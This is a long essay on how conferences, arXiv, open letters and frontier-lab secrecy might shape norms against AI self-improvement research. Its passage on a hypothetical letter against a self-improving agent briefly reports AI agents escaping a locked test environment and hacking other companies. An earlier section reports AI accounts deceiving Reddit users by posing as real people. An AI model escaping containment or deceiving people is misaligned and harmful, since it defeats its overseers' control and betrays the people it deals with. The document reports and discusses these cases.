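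The use of ethics sections also varies by country. At ACL 2021, 25% of papers with a first author in the United States had one, compared with 16% in Europe and 9% in China. Leaving out papers that had been through ethics review, the figures are 12.5% for the United States and about 3% for China. Benotti and Blackburn have heard authors say that their English is good enough for technical writing but not for an essay on benefits and harms, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese researchers care less. A joint rule of short factual questions would be fairer to authors like these than one that required an essay.

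Someone would also have to keep the policy going when the chairs change. Half of the security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that the same conference changes its guidelines every year. The researchers liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four top security conferences, rating it 4.00 out of 5 on average, but they had been told to ignore feasibility. When asked about feasibility, they doubted that enough people would serve, and wondered who would pay for the committee and whom it would answer to. Some preferred a joint body that would write the principles and leave individual cases to each conference.

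ACL has had a standing ethics committee since October 2021. It has three co-chairs who serve for five years and six members who serve for three, drawn evenly from ACL's three world regions. The committee can advise all of ACL's conferences because one society runs them. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have separate boards, and each would have to give up some control over its own programme to share one.

### The case against acting together

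If one conference wrongly refuses a paper, the author loses about ten points in the example above. If all four refuse it under a joint rule, the author loses all 68. The power to shut a paper out of all four conferences makes a joint policy stronger, but it also makes mistakes worse, and ethics reviewers make many of them. An author who has bad luck with one committee can currently try another. A joint rule would remove that second opinion unless the conferences created a proper appeal.

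Many researchers also object to the power itself. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) describes two camps in AI ethics debates. "Atomists" think scientists should establish facts and leave politicians to decide what to do with them. They cite Galileo and Soviet science as examples of what happens when an authority decides which findings are acceptable. "Holists" think researchers understand the technology better than the public does and therefore have some duty to protect the public, even if that means limiting what colleagues may do.

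The atomists' worry applies more strongly to a joint policy than to a single conference's rule. A physicist who dislikes one journal's policy can choose another, but a doctoral student in machine learning who can't publish at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR may have to change subject or leave. The holists can fairly answer that nobody has a right to a place at a conference, and that a danger to everyone is a better reason for limits than most. But a committee can't use either argument to judge whether a particular paper is dangerous, and a small joint body that judged wrongly could hold back a whole line of useful research.

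The last drawback of acting together is the loss of variety. Much of what we know about ethics rules comes from comparing venues that did different things. At NeurIPS, most authors stopped writing about impact once it became optional, while USENIX provided evidence of what happens when a conference rejects papers for leaving it out. If every conference had adopted the same rule in 2020, there would be little to compare. However, a senior security researcher complained to Hantke and colleagues that conferences run "a little too many experiments without evaluating them".

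Conferences could ask the same questions and record the same information, but each decide how to use the answers. NeurIPS and the ACL conferences already publish their checklists. If they added the same few questions about self-improving systems, thousands of accepted papers a year would include comparable answers, without any conference having to reject a paper over its answers.

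## Preprints and social media as ways around peer review

If NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR all refused a paper, its authors could still put it online the same week. Most would use arXiv, a free website where researchers in computer science, mathematics and physics post papers without waiting for peer review. Other people read, use and cite these preprints, so the authors would lose a conference publication, but the refusal wouldn't stop anyone from learning their method.

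### How arXiv works

arXiv became an independent nonprofit in July 2026, after 25 years at Cornell University. First-time authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their subject, who should make sure that the paper fits the subject but need not read it closely. A volunteer moderator then looks at it. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online.

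The moderator uses that minute to consider whether the paper is in the right category and would interest professional researchers. arXiv may also decline papers for plagiarism, images likely to cause serious offence or misrepresented data. It does not list harm to society among its reasons, so a paper is less likely to be declined for describing a dangerous method than for including an offensive image. arXiv can still decline anything at its discretion.

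arXiv's submission deadline is 14:00 US Eastern time on weekdays, and it announces new papers at 20:00 from Sunday to Thursday (*Availability of submissions*). Unless a moderator objects, a paper appears between six hours and a little over three days after submission. NeurIPS 2026, by contrast, took 141 days from its deadline to its decisions. Authors who posted a preprint on the day of the deadline could have had readers for two months before most ethics reviewers started work.

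### arXiv's new rules

Language models have made papers much easier to write, and arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year to cope:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review at a journal or conference |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement, and an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
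| October 2026 | Each submitter may send in two papers a month and have three active at once |

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first of these changes. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if they have the same problem.

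An essay arguing that work on uncontrolled superintelligence should be disreputable would be a position paper, so under this rule its authors would have to get it through peer review before posting it in arXiv's computer science section. Someone with a new way for an agent to rewrite its own training code could post it without waiting for peer review. arXiv only wanted to stop a flood of weak essays, but the rule makes critics more dependent on a conference's approval than the people they criticise.

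The one-year ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a language model wrote. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps run arXiv, gave examples reported by 404 Media, including references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts liked the policy but doubted that it could be enforced at arXiv's scale. Evidence like a fake reference is reliable because anyone can check it, but it only identifies careless authors, so a carefully written paper on self-improvement would pass.

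The monthly limit is meant to control the volume of submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that good papers could wait days or weeks because a few authors were sending in many bad ones. Submissions still rose in October, the limit's first month, when arXiv received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

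telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large teams can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who produces results quickly, though arXiv calls the limit a stopgap. It would do little to slow research towards superintelligence, because one important paper a year is well within it.

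### Famous before review

NeurIPS lets authors post preprints under their own names during review and share them on social media. It tells reviewers not to look for these preprints, but a reviewer who comes across one can still review the paper. NeurIPS also treats arXiv papers like published ones when it decides who had an idea first, so a preprint already gives its authors much of the credit they would want from a conference.

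NeurIPS may treat "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review as a violation, but does not define the term. In 2022 it had no explicit policy on social media, and Luccioni and colleagues reported a concern that a paper's visibility might influence its reviewers.

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, anonymously surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at an economics and computation conference. More than a third admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. At ICML, preprints from the ten highest-ranked institutions were also somewhat more visible outside the review process, at about 11% compared with 7% for the rest.

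It is harder to establish whether early posting helps a paper get accepted, because authors may be quicker to post their best work. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022, adjusting for topic, authors and quality. They also used citations to correct for quality they could not measure directly. If papers posted early later got more citations, they took that as a sign that those papers were better to begin with. After this correction, early posting had at most a small effect on acceptance, and the effect did not differ significantly between famous and less famous authors or institutions.

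The correction assumes that early posting does not itself affect citations, but publicity may well affect them. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied more than 8,000 papers shared between 2018 and 2023 by two popular accounts on X, those of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. The shared papers had median citation counts two to three times as high as those of papers matched on nine characteristics. If early posting gives such accounts more time to find a paper, Elazar and colleagues may have subtracted too much and underestimated the advantage.

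The influencer study has a similar weakness, because people who read hundreds of abstracts a week may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. Even if only half of the gap were due to publicity, that would still be a large effect for a single post. Weissburg and colleagues want influencers to share a more diverse range of work, as a good journalist might. Influencers could also decline to promote self-improvement research that ignored safety. They wouldn't need a committee or a written rule to do this, and an author might lose more readers that way than through a rejection from ICML. But influencers are accountable to nobody, and other accounts would quickly share whatever they left out.

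By the time an ethics reviewer asks for a paragraph on loss of control, thousands of people may have read the preprint without it, and some may have started building on the method.

### Influential papers that skipped review

Several papers that greatly advanced general capability have never appeared at a conference or in a journal. OpenAI posted its 2019 GPT-2 report on its own website. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017), a reinforcement learning paper, appeared only on arXiv, and OpenAI later used its method to train ChatGPT. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), also only on arXiv, showed that a language model's performance improves predictably with more computing power, more data and a larger model. This gave companies a reason to spend far more on training, so people who fear superintelligence might have wanted a conference to question it more than most other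 papers.

ICLR reviewed RoBERTa, a paper on training language models for longer and on more data, and rejected it. Researchers went on to use the model widely. The reasons for the rejection were scientific and are still public, but they did not make the work or its authors disreputable.

These papers became influential because other people could run the methods and see that they worked. If a conference had refused the papers on ethical grounds, it would still have had to persuade those people not to run the methods in order to limit the papers' influence.

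### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rather than in a journal or on arXiv. Under arXiv's new limit of two papers a month, one person would have needed about 30 years to submit them all.

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI warned that some results might have errors, promised to fix them quickly, and said it would keep every earlier version public.

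OpenAI corrected its manuscripts faster than any conference corrects papers. It withdrew three of them a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge.

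Readers had help from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones had none. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warns that people still have to test what AI-written code proves, and that nobody had done so systematically for these papers. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post counts about 38 results, out of 290 with code, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, offers a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, so the warning is for readers who assume that a paper with Lean code needs no further checking.

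Mathematicians had also tried to set a norm. On 29 September an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because this could create a "two-tier system" in which the companies outran everyone else. It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing power behind each result. A week later OpenAI, which had taken advice from the group, released results from a private model. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September, so at least some of the work came before the request. OpenAI reported an average of about three hours of computing per result, which partly met the second request. The group had no power to refuse publication, so OpenAI could follow as much of its advice as it liked.

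Public checking can therefore work very well for establishing correctness, at least when a result attracts experts. It worked for OpenAI's manuscripts partly because mathematicians agree on what a proof is. Similarly, anyone who doubts a new training method can run it and see whether models improve. But no program can check whether the method makes a loss of control more likely, and none of the corrections to OpenAI's manuscripts addressed how such a capable model might affect anyone's safety.

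### Rules for work that is already public

A conference could extend its rules to preprints. NeurIPS already tells authors who use its template which version to choose for a preprint, and forbids them to write "Under review at NeurIPS" on it. It could add that any preprint of a submitted paper must include the checklist, with its answers on societal impact. That would take authors almost no extra work, and readers would see the answers months earlier. Program chairs could check compliance without telling reviewers who the authors were.

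A ban on early posting would be much harsher. For several years, ACL forbade authors to post named preprints from a month before a deadline until the decision. It dropped the rule, which was meant to keep reviewing anonymous, in early 2024. A ban meant to let ethics reviewers see papers first would cause the same problems. Authors would wait months while rivals published, and other researchers would lose early access to useful work. A wrongly flagged paper would stay hidden until the mistake was corrected. People who never submit to the conference would not have to wait, so the ban would slow down the researchers most willing to follow rules.

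arXiv reaches far more papers than any conference, and there is no second arXiv of the same standing. It has also shown that it can change its rules quickly. But if moderators spent 15 minutes on the ethics of each paper, October's submissions alone would have taken about 10,500 hours, or the full-time work of some 66 people. Moderators see each paper once, without expert reports or a reply from the authors, and a mistake would affect every field that uses the site. Scientists who accept that NeurIPS can choose its own programme might reasonably refuse to let arXiv decide which ideas they may read. And authors whom it turned away could use GitHub, as OpenAI did.

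A milder approach would suit arXiv better, such as asking computer science submitters whether their system changed its own code or training and displaying the answer beside the abstract. When a posted paper breaks its policies, arXiv can already note the concern in the paper's comments field. It treats posted papers as part of the permanent record and seldom removes them, so critics could expect little more than a visible note.

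Anyone can comment publicly on a paper without permission, and the paper stays available to readers. Public comment is also the only one of these options in which colleagues express disapproval openly, which a stigma requires. ICLR already lets people comment on submissions through OpenReview. But attention is very uneven. Dozens of mathematicians discussed OpenAI's release within days, while most of the 42,152 papers that arXiv received that month will never get a public comment. A mistaken accusation can spread as fast as a good criticism, and it is harder for a student to answer than for a company with a press office. Campaigns against particular papers raise further problems.

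I expect the checklist on preprints and arXiv's extra question would do the least damage of these measures if they were mistaken, because neither stops anyone from publishing. They would also give commenters something specific to discuss.

### Who still needs acceptance

Conference acceptance still helps researchers without a reputation a great deal. A hiring committee cannot read every applicant's preprints, and a paper's presence on arXiv now shows little more than that a moderator found no problem in a brief check. As AI-written papers multiply, approval from people who have read the work may become more valuable. arXiv itself relies on such approval when it requires peer review for position papers. A widely shared post can also help a student, but few students can count on one.

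If NeurIPS rejected a paper by established staff at a frontier lab, the authors would still have readers, citations and a claim to have been first, since people would read the preprint because of their employer's reputation. Some companies now don't publish their most important results at all.

Companies sometimes want independent approval. DeepSeek posted its paper on R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, and the model was famous within days. The company still took the paper through peer review at *Nature*, which published it that September. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety. Reviewers can therefore still get something from a company whose work is already famous, if it wants to be trusted, but other developers had been copying R1's method for eight months by the time the reviewed paper appeared.

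The doctoral students whom a refusal would hurt most probably also have the least computing power with which to build anything dangerous.

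## Petitions and open letters against particular papers and models

Researchers who object to a paper that is already online can write an open letter, collect signatures and ask somebody to act. They don't need a seat on a program committee, and they can object to work that no conference reviewed. The signatures are public, so colleagues can see who disapproves.

People have used petitions and open letters to oppose AI research since at least 2017. Some got what they wanted, though not always because of the petition or letter.

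### Two studies of faces

In September 2017 the Stanford researchers Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski announced that a neural network could infer from photographs whether people were gay. They had used about 35,000 pictures from an American dating website. According to Sandelson (2018), given two new faces, one of a gay person and one of a straight person, the program correctly identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 74% for women, compared with 50% for guessing.

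The advocacy groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign responded with a joint statement but did not collect signatures. According to GCN's *LGBT+ Rights Groups Warn Of Dangers Posed By Gay Facial Recognition AI*, they called on Stanford to expose the research as dangerous and flawed, and complained that it had left out everyone who wasn't white. In a statement quoted by AlterNet (2017), a director at the Human Rights Campaign warned that a brutal regime could use such work to persecute people, and said Stanford should distance itself from "junk science".

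A journal had already accepted the paper, but the campaign won a second review. One of the journal's editors confirmed to The Outline that an ethical review was under way. KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* reports that the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, finished checking the researchers' documents in mid-September and let the paper go ahead.

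Critics who attacked the science may have done more damage. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* argues that makeup, glasses and camera angles could explain much of what the program detected, in which case it had learned how people present themselves on dating sites. The NeurIPS Code now says nobody should use surveillance to predict characteristics such as sexuality, and the 2017 dispute may have contributed to that rule.

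The second study came from Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania. Biometric Update's *Scientists, sociologists speak out against biometrics research that allegedly predicts criminals* reports that in May 2020 several professors and a doctoral student there said they could predict criminal behaviour from a person's face without bias. The university announced that Springer, a large academic publisher, would publish the paper.

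On 23 June the Coalition for Critical Technology published a letter asking Springer to withdraw the paper. VentureBeat reports that the group also wanted Springer to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, because police and courts treat people of colour more harshly and a program trained on those statistics would learn to do the same. More than 1,500 researchers signed, according to iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped*.

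Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. The book series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, a week before the letter appeared. So the letter can't have caused the rejection, though anger at the university's announcement in May may have influenced the editor. The letter might have had more effect on other work. At the end of June, a similar paper in a Springer journal was retracted by its authors because they had not sought ethics approval.

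### Two boycotts in 2018

KAIST, a South Korean university, opened a research centre for defence and AI in February 2018 with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Future of Life Institute (2018) cites a Korean newspaper report that the partners meant to join the global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, organised a boycott by more than 50 AI researchers in 30 countries. They promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They said they had "sought but not received" such assurances beforehand (Crowder, 2018).

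KAIST replied within hours that it had no plans to build killer robots. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* reports that the researchers ended the boycott the following Monday.

This is the clearest success among these campaigns, but KAIST gave up very little. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, the university had vehemently denied that it intended to work on autonomous weapons, so it promised not to do something it said it had never planned. Walsh also told NDTV that it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful control of an unmanned submarine, one of the centre's first projects, while it was underwater and unable to communicate. The researchers had asked for an assurance but had not asked for inspections.

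In the same month Thomas Dietterich, who now helps run arXiv, organised a much larger boycott over access to papers. *Nature*'s publisher was about to start a journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and planned to charge readers, which most machine learning journals don't do (Retraction Watch, 2018). Signatories pledged not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. Price (2018) reports in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* that about 3,000 people had signed by 15 May.

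The journal's staff replied politely that it could "co-exist" with free journals (quoted in The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal*, 2018). The journal began publishing in January 2019 as planned and has done well. Because the publisher wanted papers from many disciplines, it could find authors and reviewers who had never heard of the petition.

Dietterich had been part of a smaller and more effective protest in 2001. Techdirt (2018) reports that 40 people resigned from the editorial board of another subscription journal, *Machine Learning*. They moved to a new free journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which became one of the most respected in the field. A publisher can do without most of 3,000 possible contributors, but losing the 40 people who run a journal all at once is a serious problem.

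### GPT-4chan and the Reddit experiment

Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular machine learning videos, trained a language model on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism. In 2022 Kilcher used the model, GPT-4chan, to post over 30,000 messages there without saying that a bot had written them, and later called the posting a prank.

Hugging Face, the company that hosted the model for download, restricted access on 7 June. Its chief executive called the posting "pretty bad and inappropriate" (Fortune, 2022). Kilcher asked critics to name a concrete instance of harm and complained that they ignored the question.

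Later that month Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a letter condemning what Kilcher had done. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train such a model, for example to detect hate speech, but objected to using it on people. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, they wrote that Kilcher's actions "deserve censure" but didn't ask any institution to do anything, and Hugging Face had already acted.

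Many prominent colleagues signed this letter, so it should have stigmatised Kilcher if a letter alone could. Yet he went on to help lead OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, and NeurIPS accepted the project's paper in 2023. This is a reasonable outcome, since few people would want one bad decision to end a career, but it suggests that the effect of censure fades quickly when there is no penalty.

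In 2025 the objections came from the people researchers had experimented on. A team at the University of Zurich had spent four months running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, and nobody on the forum had consented to take part. A moderator told Retraction Watch that in some comments the AI claimed to be a black man or a survivor of sexual assault (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

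The team told the forum's moderators about the study only after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and demanded a public apology and a commitment not to publish the study. The Decoder reports that the university's ethics committee considered the data important, and the researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation. Reddit then banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that within days the university said the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. The faculty's ethics committee promised stricter reviews.

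It is hard to tell how much the moderators achieved and how much Reddit's lawyers did. But the moderators spoke for the people the researchers had deceived, which gave them an advantage that professors' signatures could not.

### What the successful campaigns had in common

| Case | Signatures | Did most colleagues already see a wrong? | Who could comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation study, 2017 | None collected | Disputed | Journal, university | Extra review, then publication |
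| KAIST, 2018 | More than 50 | Yes | University president | Assurance within hours |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | About 3,000 | Many disliked paywalls | Publisher, by changing its business plan | Launched as planned |
| Criminality paper, 2020 | More than 1,500 | Yes | Publisher | Already rejected |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | 360 | Yes | Nobody asked to act | Censure only |
| Reddit experiment, 2025 | None collected | Yes | Researchers, university | Study unpublished |

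The number of signatures is almost no guide to the result. All six campaigns named a target, so the complaint was clear. The KAIST and Reddit campaigns also opposed something most researchers already thought wrong, and asked for something an institution or a few people could do immediately. KAIST's president could make a promise, and the Zurich team could decide not to publish its manuscript. By contrast, the publisher of *Nature Machine Intelligence* would have had to give up a new product or the income from it.

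Six cases are too few to prove much, and they are famous ones. Many other letters must have got about 40 signatures and no reply, and some of them probably met all the same conditions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The largest petition about AI research, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, targets no paper or company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in." By 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures, more than 2,000 times as many as Walsh collected against KAIST.

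People who signed the KAIST letter promised to do something, and colleagues could notice if they broke the promise. A reviewer who signs the Statement can still recommend a paper on self-improving agents without contradicting it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the launch announcement, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. HyperAgents, the self-improvement paper at NeurIPS 2026, describes no such system, so the researchers who wrote it could sign too.

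The signatories don't all read the sentence the same way either. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

This vagueness has advantages. Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, could both sign, though they would probably not have agreed on a list of forbidden training methods. The organisers want governments to act, and legislators are used to turning general demands into definitions. A year later, no government had adopted the prohibition, although Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination. A year is a short time for an international agreement. However, a program chair who wanted to act on the Statement would have to write the rule from scratch.

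Some letters from 2026 are more specific. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) demands that developers not design AI systems to "autonomously self-improve". Taken literally, that would cover HyperAgents, but the Declaration is not a request to a conference.

On 28 July employees of frontier labs published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories see a "real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They did not promise to stop any work themselves, and said each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

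In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a letter against Anthropic. The letter accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its safety pledges. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reports that the letter had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, a day after it was published.

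This letter comes closest of the 2026 letters to an attempt at stigma, because it targets what people think of Anthropic and its employees. It makes no specific demand that Anthropic could meet, and the company's shares began trading as planned. The signatories also had different reasons for signing. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that they include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. They presumably object to Anthropic's power or to what they see as hypocrisy, and would not call research on self-improvement disreputable.

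### Mob pressure, mistakes and publicity

In a reply printed in The Advocate, Wang and Kosinski accused their critics of a smear campaign. They argued that if their findings were wrong, they had raised a false alarm in good faith, and if the findings were right, dismissing them would endanger the gay people the critics wanted to protect. Researchers who publish on AI self-improvement could similarly argue that people can't prepare for a danger they refuse to look at. Sandelson answers that calling critics political is a way to silence them, and that the study itself rested on political assumptions.

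The more serious worry is that mob pressure falls on people unequally. A famous professor risks little by signing, while a doctoral student whose paper attracts 1,500 signatures may struggle to find a job. Colleagues may also sign because they fear being missing from the list. Organisers can reduce the harm by addressing the publisher or university and leaving out junior authors' names. Pressure also doesn't always succeed. The American Psychological Association, for example, looked into the complaints about the 2017 study and sided with its authors.

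Letter-writers also get things wrong. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign wrongly said that the 2017 paper had not been peer-reviewed. The Coalition for Critical Technology trusted a university's announcement about a paper that Springer had rejected. In 2023 more than 1,800 people signed a call for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Four experts whose work it cited expressed concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Writing to the other side first, as Walsh did with KAIST, would prevent many such mistakes.

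Open letters publicize the papers they criticize, which is a bigger problem for self-improvement than for the earlier cases. Critics of the face studies could say that the methods didn't work, so readers who believed them had no reason to try the methods. People who fear a self-improving agent would have to warn that it works or soon will, which is what its authors would like everyone to hear. A letter adds little to the attention a famous lab's paper already gets, but it could draw readers to an obscure preprint, so in that case a private message to the authors would be wiser.

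### A letter against a self-improving agent

Suppose a university group posts a preprint about an agent that rewrites its own training code. NeurIPS accepts the paper, and the group promises to release the code in December.

Critics could write an open letter calling HyperAgents reckless research and asking NeurIPS to withdraw it. The letter would name a specific paper and request something NeurIPS could do. But NeurIPS would probably refuse, because most machine learning researchers don't consider such work wrong and the conference would have to explain why it had accepted the paper. The letter would then bring the authors more readers and sympathy.

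The critics could instead ask the authors to withhold the code until outside researchers had tried to stop the agent while it was running, and ask NeurIPS to publish the result with the paper. Colleagues who think superintelligence is a fantasy could still sign such a request, because careless containment has already hurt people. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. As with the comments on Reddit, hardly anyone would defend a break-in. If the authors replied that the danger was speculative, the critics could quote the 1,324 frontier lab employees who call the risk real.

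The second letter would have a good chance of success because the researchers could run the test, publish the result and carry on, as KAIST carried on after giving its assurance. For the same reason, it would do less to make the research disreputable. Liang and Reich drew a similar line when they condemned Kilcher's use of a model but not his training of it. Several such letters might still make it disreputable to release a self-improving agent without showing that people can stop it.

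If the critics publicly named the authors while NeurIPS was still reviewing the paper, they would destroy their anonymity and might turn reviewers against the paper. The critics should publish the open letter after the decision but before the authors finish the final version.

They should also choose carefully whom to ask for signatures. If 200 of the area chairs at NeurIPS 2025, about 12%, had refused to serve until the conference adopted a rule on containment, the program chairs would have had to find other people to handle about 2,600 papers. That would have worried the organisers far more than another 100,000 online signatures, but each of the 200 would have given up a position that many researchers want.

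## Frontier labs that no longer publish, and the influence that remains

Reviewers and letter-writers can object only to work they know about. Until about 2022, the companies that trained the most capable AI models usually explained how they trained them, often in conference papers. The leading American labs now explain much less. If they don't need conferences, a norm that conferences enforce might affect everyone except the people most likely to build superintelligence.

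### How three companies became more secretive

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and training data. *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI posted in March 2023, gives only an outline. GPT-4 is a Transformer that learned to predict the next piece of text from public and licensed data. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers. The company withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power it used, and how it built the dataset and trained the model.

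OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gave two reasons for withholding technical details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Either one would justify secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much weight safety had. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who predicted that everyone would soon see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". The paper also mentions a less flattering explanation, that labs became secretive when their models became worth money.

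The Financial Times revealed Google DeepMind's limits on publishing in April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing.

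Later that year The Information reported that Meta had added a review before its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, could publish. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, was so annoyed that he talked to colleagues about whether to quit as its chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in heise online's *FAIR*, said the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts could be accurate, since an extra review can delay or discourage a paper without forbidding it. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports that LeCun announced in November that he was leaving.

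By 2026 labs were withholding some models as well as methods. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, for example, came from a model that the public could not use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed researchers about what companies would do with AI that could carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. Others thought companies might sell a weaker version and keep the full one.

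### Company papers at the main conferences

Ashurst and colleagues found that at least 304 NeurIPS papers in 2020, more than 16% of the total, had an author from Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. IntuitionLabs reports that Google counted 175 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, equal to about 3% of the main-track total. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Google may have counted differently or left out some of its researchers. But the conference had nearly tripled in size since 2020, so Google would have needed about 850 papers to keep its share.

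Other counts show a gentler decline. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traces funding from the largest technology companies, and *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers natural language processing research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the 100 most cited AI papers of each year.

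| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
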